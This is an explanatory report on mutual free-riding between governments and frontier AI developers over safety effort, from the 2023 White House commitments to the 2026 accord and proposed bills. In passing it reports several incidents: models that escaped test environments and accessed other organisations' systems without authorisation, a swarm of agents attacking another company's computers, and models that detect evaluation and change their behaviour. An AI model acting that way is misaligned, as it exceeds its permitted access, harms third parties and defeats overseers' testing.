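# Mutual free-riding between governments and AI developers over safety costs

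## What governments and AI developers each expect the other to do

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their models are useful but carry risks, some of which fall on people who don't use them. In July 2023, seven companies promised the US government that they would test their models for the ability to help with biological and chemical weapons, break into computer systems, and copy themselves. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists these dangers alongside more familiar ones, such as bias.

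Developers and governments can both lower the risk from an AI system, but doing so takes safety effort, meaning money, staff, delay and forgone revenue. Whichever of them makes the effort bears the burden, while both benefit from safer technology, so each has a reason to let the other go first. On the pessimistic account, governments leave the safety work to firms, while firms hold back until governments impose binding rules on all of them. The result would be less safety effort than both would willingly have made if each had been sure the other would do its part.

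The mutual expectation goes back to the 2023 promises. The Biden administration called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that new laws and enforcement would have to follow. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The government was therefore relying on the firms to act until it did, and the firms expected the government to take over later. This is understandable, since legislation is slow and somebody has to start, but it becomes a problem if the law never arrives or if the work done in the meantime is inadequate because everyone regards it as provisional.

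### What each side can contribute

Most of what developers have offered is voluntary commitments, which are public promises, often made to a government, that carry no legal penalty of their own if broken. The 2023 commitments covered testing, including "red-teaming", in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it can do. They also covered the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, so the companies agreed to restrict access to the weights to staff whose jobs require it and to run programmes against insider theft. They also agreed to publish a report with each significant release, describing the safety tests they had run and the limitations they had found.

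Delay was added to the list of expectations in May 2024, when 16 organisations at a summit in Seoul promised to publish what are now usually called frontier safety frameworks. A framework is a developer's own policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each signatory to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If no safeguard could keep a model below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it. The company sets the threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed it.

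Firms have stronger commercial reasons to make some of these contributions than others. The 2023 signatories described red-teaming as essential for building successful products, and they promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. A company would protect its weights from theft even if it did not care about the public. It has a much weaker commercial reason to delay a finished model for three months, or to publish a flaw that its rivals can advertise. If firms are holding back, they are probably doing so on delay and disclosure.

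Governments can legislate, fund bodies that test models, inspect companies and punish them. The US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers give CAISI access by agreement and frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Officials from several agencies take part in the evaluations. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which no company could arrange by itself.

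In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills that show what a US government with more legal power might do. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, whereas the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. Even under the SAFE AI Act, most measures would not take effect for 18 months.

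Such measures require money and scarce technical staff. A government's leaders may also fear that the measures will slow growth, and giving up growth for safety is roughly comparable to a firm postponing a launch. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump issued in June 2026, opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

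### Public goods and free-riding

Economists call something a public good when people can enjoy it whether or not they paid for it, and when one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Free-riding means contributing less to a shared benefit because someone else will supply it. In the philosopher Tim Juvshik's example of a city subway, everyone gains if everyone pays, but each resident does better by keeping their money and letting the others fund the trains.

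Some invented numbers make the pull plain. Suppose a thousand residents could each pay $100, and every dollar buys two dollars' worth of service, spread evenly over the city. If all of them pay, each gets $200 of service for $100. But one resident's own $100 buys $200 of service for a thousand people, which is 20 cents for the resident who paid. Whatever the others do, keeping the $100 is the better bargain, and if everybody works this out there is no subway. (A real subway has turnstiles, which makes it an imperfect public good. Nobody can put a turnstile in front of a lower risk of an AI-assisted attack.)

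By definition, a government or developer is free-riding only if it does little because it expects the other to do the work. A resident who pays nothing toward a subway because she has no money, or because she thinks it is a waste, is not free-riding. Similarly, a government that does little about AI risk because it believes the risk is small may be mistaken, but it is not free-riding. Low effort on both sides would therefore not be enough to establish mutual free-riding.

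Juvshik's *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* describes free-riding among companies and among countries. If some companies paused their experiments, others would have a financial interest in continuing, and would later share the benefits of the safer technology the pause produced. Likewise, Juvshik argues that if the United States regulated AI research, China and Japan could free-ride by continuing their own programmes. He proposes enforceable regulation, supported by international cooperation.

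That remedy assumes a government willing to bear its share of the cost, which is in doubt when each side defers to the other. The relation between a government and a developer also differs from the subway example, in some ways that make free-riding less likely and others that make it more likely. A government can compel a firm to contribute, whereas subway passengers cannot compel each other. Governments and developers also contribute different things, which may be worth little separately, as a testing laboratory is without a model to test. If there were two residents instead of a thousand, each dollar paid would return a full dollar to the payer, who would then lose nothing by contributing. Waiting is therefore less inevitable between two large parties than in a crowd, although the AI industry has several firms facing many governments.

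Free-riding between governments and developers is easily confused with free-riding among firms or among states. On 1 December 2026, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Anthropic's chief executive had again asked for federal rules on all frontier companies. A firm could make such a request because it is leaving the work to the state, or because it would gladly do more but fears being undercut by rivals. In the second case, the free-riding is between firms, and government regulation is the proposed remedy. Similarly, a government that declines to regulate for fear of losing ground to China may be leaving the work to developers, or it may be willing to regulate but fear that other states won't.

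### Chronology, July 2023 to December 2026

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agree to eight voluntary commitments, as recorded in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023).
- November 2023: At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, four developers agree to testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.
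- 21 May 2024: Sixteen organisations join the Seoul commitments, in AGORA's copy of the text.
- August 2024: The US testing body announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, MeriTalk reports.
- January 2025: President Trump signs the order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", per Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.
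- Later in 2025: California passes its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the law that Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, reviews a year on.
- December 2025: A further order addresses state AI regulations and creates an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, also per Taft.
- 5 May 2026: NIST announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: Executive Order 14409 encourages developers to give the government early access to models, without requiring it, in the summary by Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).
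- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign a voluntary accord at the White House, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.
- 3 December 2026: The White House publishes the accord's first deadlines, with external auditors due by 31 December, reports Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.
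- 4 December 2026: Three bills on frontier AI are before Congress, by the count of Hashim and colleagues, and none has passed.

### Three readings of the record

Mutual free-riding is one explanation of these dates. If it is right, we would expect officials to cite company promises as a reason to postpone legislation, and companies to cite the absence of law as a reason to do less than they could. Each side would do less when the other did more. Most of the safety work done would also benefit whoever did it, so companies would guard model weights well but rarely delay releases and disclose little. A binding rule on one party would increase the total amount of safety work, because that party could no longer wait for the other to act. The explanation would be weaker if either side regularly took on burdensome work with no sign that the other would otherwise have to do it.

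The record may instead reflect an efficient division of labour. Developers know their models, governments have legal force and secret intelligence, and duplicating each other's work would be wasteful. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argued that policymakers should encourage those who know the most to set the standards, and that neither government nor individual companies could do the oversight alone. It cited American finance as a precedent, where an industry body writes the code and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Evidence for this reading would be that tasks match abilities, that every important task has an owner, and that somebody competent checks the work government has handed over. CAISI's evaluations are a fair example of matching tasks to abilities.

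The checking is harder to take for granted. The same Brookings commentary objected to purely voluntary codes because they are only as good as their weakest member and lack enforcement, so it supports a supervised division of labour but offers little support for an unsupervised one. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what it oversees, but recent models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI and rated voluntary laboratory commitments the weakest institutional design, though he described them as "the actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable systems. He acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgments. Still, a government that cannot tell whether a company's tests are any good is relying on the company's word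 rather than dividing the labour.

The promises may instead be a normal voluntary stage before law, in which a few years of practice may teach legislators what to require. The 2023 commitments were written with the expectation that they would be replaced. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that even the September 2026 accord accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps". If this reading is right, the substance of the promises should appear in statutes with penalties attached, and companies should accept the change. California's law and the bills in Congress support this reading. A series of new promises, each replacing the last without becoming law, would be evidence against it. Because the voluntary stage has no end date, judging whether legislation is overdue requires an outside comparison,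 such as how long other industries took to move from promises to statutes.

A single event rarely shows whether one side is free-riding on the other. In late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly, Politico reported that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised. The firms may have been saving themselves trouble at the public's expense, or the arrangement may have been too new to run smoothly. The 40-odd American evaluations completed two years later make the second explanation somewhat more believable, though they were done for a different government. Governments and developers may also be dividing some tasks sensibly, such as weapons testing, while free-riding over delay.

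Several kinds of evidence bear on the choice. Government and company records come first because they contain the reasons people gave at the time, although people who are waiting for someone else to pay seldom say so. Audits of what developers delivered can measure their effort, but not what the same firms would have done had governments acted differently. Economic models and simulations address that question by working out when two parties who could both pay end up paying too little. Statistical studies of voluntary programmes in older industries, and histories of safety checks that governments handed to the companies they were regulating, can test whether real firms behave as the models assume. Experiments on blame test another motive, which is that officials may delegate safety work so that someone else will be at fault when it fails. Laws that make firms write rules and follow them, and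 markets in private oversight, offer the most practical test because they change who must act and who must pay.

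## Government records: why states relied on voluntary promises

Officials have explained their reliance on company promises in fact sheets, speeches, executive orders and the promises themselves, and their explanation has changed. In 2023 the US government presented voluntary commitments as a way to act while it prepared binding rules, but by September 2026 the president was presenting them as an alternative to such rules. British ministers promised a law and then repeatedly delayed it.

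### The White House commitments of 2023

The eight promises in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* vary widely in how much work they involve. Companies agreed to test their models, guard the weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and mark AI-generated audio and video so that people could recognise it. The last promise was to help build AI that would fight climate change and detect cancer early. Those are worthy aims, but building AI is already these companies' business, so the promise hardly counts as safety effort.

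The government asked for little that anyone could measure. Companies promised to give "significant attention" to biological and cyber risks, but the commitments set no minimum tests, budget or deadline. They would publish the results of dangerous-capability tests only to the extent they judged responsible, which is reasonable because full results could help people misuse a model. Officials might learn the rest through a general promise to share information, but that promise gave them no right to see any particular result. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than the company's best existing model, so they exempted products already on sale and weaker new models.

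Because the promises were meant to last until regulation arrived, companies could not say they had lapsed while Congress was still arguing. But this also meant the government never had a deadline for deciding what to do next. If the promises had expired after two years, officials would have had to renew them, strengthen them or replace them with a law, and any of these would have required someone to look at how well they had worked.

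In September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. It also listed what the government was already doing, including $140 million for seven new AI research institutes, a two-year competition to protect important software with AI, and forthcoming guidance on how federal agencies should use AI. Most of this was research spending or internal administration, and none of it put a new legal duty on frontier developers.

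President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers report their largest training runs to the government and hand over the results of their red-team tests. The government does not seem to have been content to leave the work to firms, since it had obtained promises in July, said that binding obligations would follow, and imposed some within about three months. But these obligations were weak because a president can revoke an executive order as easily as sign one, and Congress did not pass a statute to secure them.

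### Bletchley, Seoul and the postponed British bill

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in a speech a few days before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He also objected that only the companies building AI were testing it for safety, and said they should not be "marking their own homework". He announced an AI Safety Institute that would do its own testing.

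Sunak was therefore proposing to build expertise first and legislate later. The British state spent money and committed scarce staff to this, so it was doing more than waiting for companies to act. But the institute had no legal power to demand access to a model, so when developers were slow to provide it the following spring, the institute could only ask again. The 28 countries that signed the summit's declaration, along with the European Union, said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems but did not make it a legal duty.

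In February 2024 the British government wrote that AI would eventually require legislation in every country, once understanding of the risks had matured. This position was reasonable, but the government did not say what mature understanding would look like, so a minister could always say it was too early to legislate.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean hosts obtained a deadline and a promise that the White House had not. Companies had to publish their frontier safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and they promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce enough. The sixteen signatories included firms from the Middle East and Asia, such as China's Zhipu AI. Promises had an advantage over statutes here because no single legislature could have bound all of these firms. However, the hosts did not ask for common thresholds.

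British ministers then promised to legislate. The Labour party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, in which a new government lists its planned laws, mentioned such requirements without naming a bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill would come within a year and would make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the new Trump administration. In June 2025 the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year, so that ministers could prepare a broader bill that would also deal with copyright.

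Kyle had described the voluntary arrangements as working well enough, which may have made delay easier to accept. But ministers reportedly delayed because they were waiting for Washington and then for a bigger bill, and neither reason had much to do with how much safety work the companies were doing.

### American policy from January 2025 to the unpublished framework

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, described the Biden policies as "overreaching and harmful" and noted that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan had called for removing onerous regulations that hindered American leadership. VOA, the government's international broadcaster, quoted Trump as saying at an order signing that winning the AI race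 would mean having to "cut through thickets of regulation".

The administration still supported testing. The same Action Plan called for the government to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, and CAISI signed three more testing agreements with developers in May 2026. The June 2026 order added a classified system for benchmarking models and a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). So the government was increasing its own safety effort on weapons and hacking while it opposed legal duties for developers. It seems to have been acting more on a narrow view of which risks are the government's responsibility than on a general wish to leave safety to others.

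In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order with an aim similar to the ban's. The White House said the order would protect innovation from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. The administration also wanted Congress to preempt state laws by passing a national law that overrides them. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the White House proposed this without any new regulatory body.

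The federal government's attack on state laws is hard to explain as free-riding. If it wanted safety work done at someone else's expense, it would benefit from California's regulation and have no reason to take the state's regulators to court. The administration's behaviour makes more sense if it thought state rules did more harm than good, or if it wanted one national rule but had not yet agreed on it. Either position could be mistaken and could leave too little safety work done, but the cause and the remedy would differ from those for free-riding.

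The June order left the details of early government access to new models to a voluntary framework, which the administration then kept confidential. On 9 September 2026, a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They welcomed the effort but wanted the review process developed in the open. Nearly a month later, Democrats in Congress were still asking for the text (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

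A list of the government's classified tests would help an adversary, so there is good reason to keep some details of the arrangement secret. There is much less reason to hide how early companies provide a model or what happens when officials find something alarming. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how much the companies agreed to do, and legislators who might want to make the arrangement law do not know what they would be enacting.

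### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

By mid-September 2026 several technology executives were publicly asking for regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said their warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond the tests.

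The administration responded with another set of promises. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of text and a page of signatures, with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed the July 2023 commitments, did not sign. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, not a term for a future machine smarter than people, and that he ordered federal agencies to adopt the name the same day.

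The companies agreed to what the accord calls "four layers of controls and auditing". Mascellino set them out as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
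3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Large banks use a similar arrangement, in which one group is supposed to run a control, another to check it and a third to oversee both. The four-layer arrangement clearly improves on the 2023 commitments, which had outside experts help attack the model but gave nobody outside the company the job of checking its safeguards. But it is weaker than what companies had already promised at Seoul, in that none of the four layers sets a threshold for intolerable risk or commits a company to hold back a model it cannot make safe. A firm could satisfy all four and never delay a launch, as long as its auditor and board accepted the fixes.

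The government has no place in the four layers either. The auditor reports to the board, which reports to nobody. Banks also have supervisors, who can demand the reports and punish a bank if they find them unsatisfactory.

The accord created no new legal requirements and no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Huang argued that safety and innovation do not conflict, because safety is how companies earn trust. Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

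A blunter *Newsweek* commentary, summarised in Newsroom America's *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026), objected that AI cannot conceive of morality and that morality is hardly the word one associates with corporate boardrooms. The first objection is irrelevant because the promise is supposed to bind executives, not models. The second is stronger but incomplete, because companies do sometimes keep promises to avoid embarrassment. That only works if somebody notices the breach, and unlike the 2023 commitments, the four layers do not include a public report.

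The accord also lacked dates at first. On 3 December the companies agreed to set up the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee by then. Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted Semafor's description of the accord as still "nonbinding".

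These dates came from a meeting with a new task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force had begun work in October by telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The warning introduced a regulatory threat, which is how likely firms think it is that binding rules will follow if voluntary effort falls short. The threat is probably weak while the president is telling reporters that the companies should police themselves.

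### Five explanations in officials' own words

Official documents show the reasons governments were willing to give, but they are poor evidence of private motives, particularly unflattering ones such as wanting someone else to pay or take the blame. Dates and actions are harder to misrepresent than reasons. A fair test is therefore to assume each stated reason was sincere and check whether the government then acted accordingly.

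Lack of expertise was a believable reason for relying on voluntary promises in 2023. The White House commitments described the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and Sunak said much the same about AI in general. Both governments then funded testing bodies, as one would expect if they lacked expertise. The reason had weakened by 2026, when CAISI was evaluating models regularly. Yet the accord gave CAISI no role and had companies rely on their own staff and on auditors they hired. Some of the difficulty remains, because a government that can test a model may still not know when to forbid its release. But one might have expected the American government to rely on promises less as it gained expertise over those three years, and it relied on them more.

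Officials in 2023 also appealed to speed, since companies could start immediately while legislation would take time. This is a good explanation for a first round of promises but a poor one for a fourth or fifth. A stronger argument is that AI changes so quickly that any statute will soon be out of date. That may be true of a law that names particular tests or amounts of computing power, but it is hardly true of the accord's four layers, which do not mention any technical limit. Congress could require companies to have an external auditor and a board committee, and the requirement would make as much sense for next year's models as for this year's.

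A related reason was doubt about the right rule, which the British government expressed most openly when it said that legislation should wait until understanding had matured. A government with this doubt should want experiments. Fifty states trying different rules would produce some of the evidence it lacks, though they would also impose the compliance costs that Trump objected to in his order. His administration wanted to stop the state experiments before it had a national rule to replace them, so doubt cannot have been its main reason. Doubt about the right limit on a model's capabilities also doesn't justify leaving out a duty to report incidents, because a government would learn from those reports what the limit should be.

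Rivalry with China is the most consistent theme in the Trump administration's own statements. The Action Plan presented AI as a race, and Trump called winning it a test "unlike anything since the dawn of the space age". Shortly after the accord, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). An administration that believed regulation would lose the race would act much as this one did, including towards the states. If that belief drove its policy, the free-riding is between countries rather than between the government and the companies.

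Rivalry is only part of the explanation. Sunak invited China to Bletchley, and the Biden administration gave other reasons for its promises. Some legislators also see the competition as a reason to pass laws. According to a summary by Newsroom America, *Newsweek* reported that rivalry with China was producing an unusually broad consensus in Congress about AI legislation. This is plausible, since a law against careless handling of model weights would make it harder for China to steal them.

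Official documents are least useful for assessing lobbying as an explanation, because a minister who drops a bill after a company complains is unlikely to put that in a fact sheet. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it is for the public's benefit or the incumbent's. In September 2026, some of the largest developers were asking for rules and the administration was resisting. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vance preferred working with the companies to regulating them. This counts against the view that the leading companies simply talked the government out of regulating. However, they may have supported regulation in general while opposing most specific proposals, or investors and smaller firms may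 have been lobbying against regulation.

The closest match to mutual free-riding comes from September 2026, when Congress held back just as companies made new promises. On the day of the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had already reported that Trump opposed regulation and Congress lacked a consensus. The president's opposition came first, so the companies' promises cannot have caused it. The promises may have made it easier for wavering legislators to do nothing, but that would be a smaller effect, and no public document would reveal it.

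### Promises as preparation for law

Voluntary practice has a serious defence, and the companies gave a version of it in the 2023 commitments, which they described as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". On this view, a government that legislates too early will require the wrong tests, and companies will spend their money on satisfying the law instead of reducing the risk. If companies first try several approaches, everyone can see what is practicable. The legislature can then make the best practice compulsory, including for companies that refused to join voluntarily. This defence justifies delay only if the delay leads to better rules.

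The record since 2023 is short, but it allows a rough count.

| Promise | Who obtained it | Binding law by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July and September 2023 | United States | Reporting duties by executive order in October 2023, revoked in January 2025; no federal statute |
| Testing before release, Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain and other governments | British bill promised in 2024, then repeatedly postponed |
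| Safety frameworks, Seoul, May 2024 | Britain and South Korea | South Korean AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024; California law of 2025 |
| CAISI testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | United States | None; the June 2026 order left access voluntary |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | United States | None; bills before Congress |

Only one of these five sets of promises led the American government to impose a binding duty on developers, and that duty lasted less than fifteen months. The accord is ten weeks old, which is too new to fairly count as a failure. The older cases have had more time, and in two of them the government involved had said that a law was coming.

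The defence is stronger if one looks beyond the governments that collected the promises. South Korea's law includes risk-management duties for the largest models. California made large developers publish the kind of safety framework that companies had been writing voluntarily since Seoul. Its legislators could require this partly because several companies had already done it, showing that it was possible. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models draw on similar practice. Companies' voluntary practice gave lawmakers something to copy, but it is difficult to say how much the promises contributed, since the European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021 and South Korea's bill had its own history.

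So voluntary practice can become the basis for workable law, provided that some legislature is free to use it. The Trump administration's campaign against state laws threatens this, because the states have been readier to legislate than Congress has. Secrecy threatens it too. Under the accord, companies will soon learn how to hire an external auditor for a frontier model, what the auditor needs to see, and how much the audit costs. Congress would need to know this before making audits compulsory, but the auditors' reports will go to the companies' boards.

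## Company records: calls for rules that bind every developer

OpenAI and Microsoft both called for binding rules in May 2023, two months before the White House commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency to license the most capable models, which could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. Microsoft published a blueprint that would have licensed both powerful models and the data centres that train them. Under either scheme, a careful company would have had less reason to fear that a careless rival would get to market first.

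By March 2025 OpenAI wanted much less regulation, and it asked the Trump administration to shield developers from state AI laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Two months later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for American leadership, although the licensing agency he had earlier proposed would have imposed much the same requirement.

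Anthropic, by contrast, moved toward stricter rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Amodei, explained that the company had until then mostly supported transparency rules, which would require developers to disclose safety procedures and report incidents. He thought a law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have required the wrong tests. Now that the risks were visible, he wanted a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to submit their largest models to testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

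By July the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published plans too. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all three men wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models, and about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within a day. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

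The requests became more specific on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five things a law should contain: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for government action that week. They quoted Amodei's reason for not relying on promises: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

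### Whether government may block a model

The companies agree most about testing and least about what should happen when a model fails. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the main policy statements of five developers. On the power to block a model, the positions were these:

| Company | Proposed arrangement | Could government block a model? |
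|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency with power to test frontier models | Yes, if the risk of catastrophic harm is significant |
| Microsoft (2023) | Licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train them | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Not at officials' discretion |
| OpenAI | CAISI becomes the government's central testing body | Not stated |
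| Meta | Companies share partly trained models and technical staff with the government during training | No |

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month". OpenAI's silence matters nearly as much as Meta's refusal. If officials can test a model but cannot block its release, the developer still decides whether to delay.

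In his November essay, Amodei asked for more than Anthropic had in its earlier proposals. He wrote that government should be able to block training and internal use as well as public releases, but through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Parekh recalled that in June 2026 the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Anthropic therefore probably has its own interest in a statute that defines when the government can intervene.

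### California's SB 1047

In 2024, AI developers that had voiced general support for regulation faced a specific bill in California, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The state attorney general could have sued violators, but developers would not have needed the state's permission to release a model, so the bill was milder than Altman's proposal for a licensing agency.

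OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. In August 2024 the company wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta publishes the weights of some models, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't shut down the copies or control what other people do with them.

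Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill if legislators changed it. It objected to a new state agency and to penalties before any harm had occurred. Legislators then dropped the agency, removed criminal penalties for false statements, and limited when the attorney general could seek penalties before a disaster. They also replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard for developers with the less strict "reasonable care". Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", but added that he was not certain. Musk, whose company would have had to comply, said the decision was tough but that California should probably pass the bill.

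The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. A less demanding California law in 2025 required developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but did not require an outside audit. Anthropic endorsed it.

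OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 doesn't show that its call for regulation was insincere, and it had said it wanted a federal rule. But when it approached the federal government seven months later, it asked for a voluntary partnership and protection from state laws. If it had objected only to states making the rules, one would expect it to have asked for a binding federal rule. Pielemeier and colleagues found that by 2026 OpenAI had changed its position on state laws and wanted every one to require independent audits, a public safety framework and incident reporting, all of which SB 1047 would have required in some form.

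### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing privately with congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that evaluators would have needed no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. It was considerably weaker on evaluators and blocking than Amodei's public proposal in June, which asked for evaluators authorised and inspected by the government and a power to block models that posed unacceptable risks.

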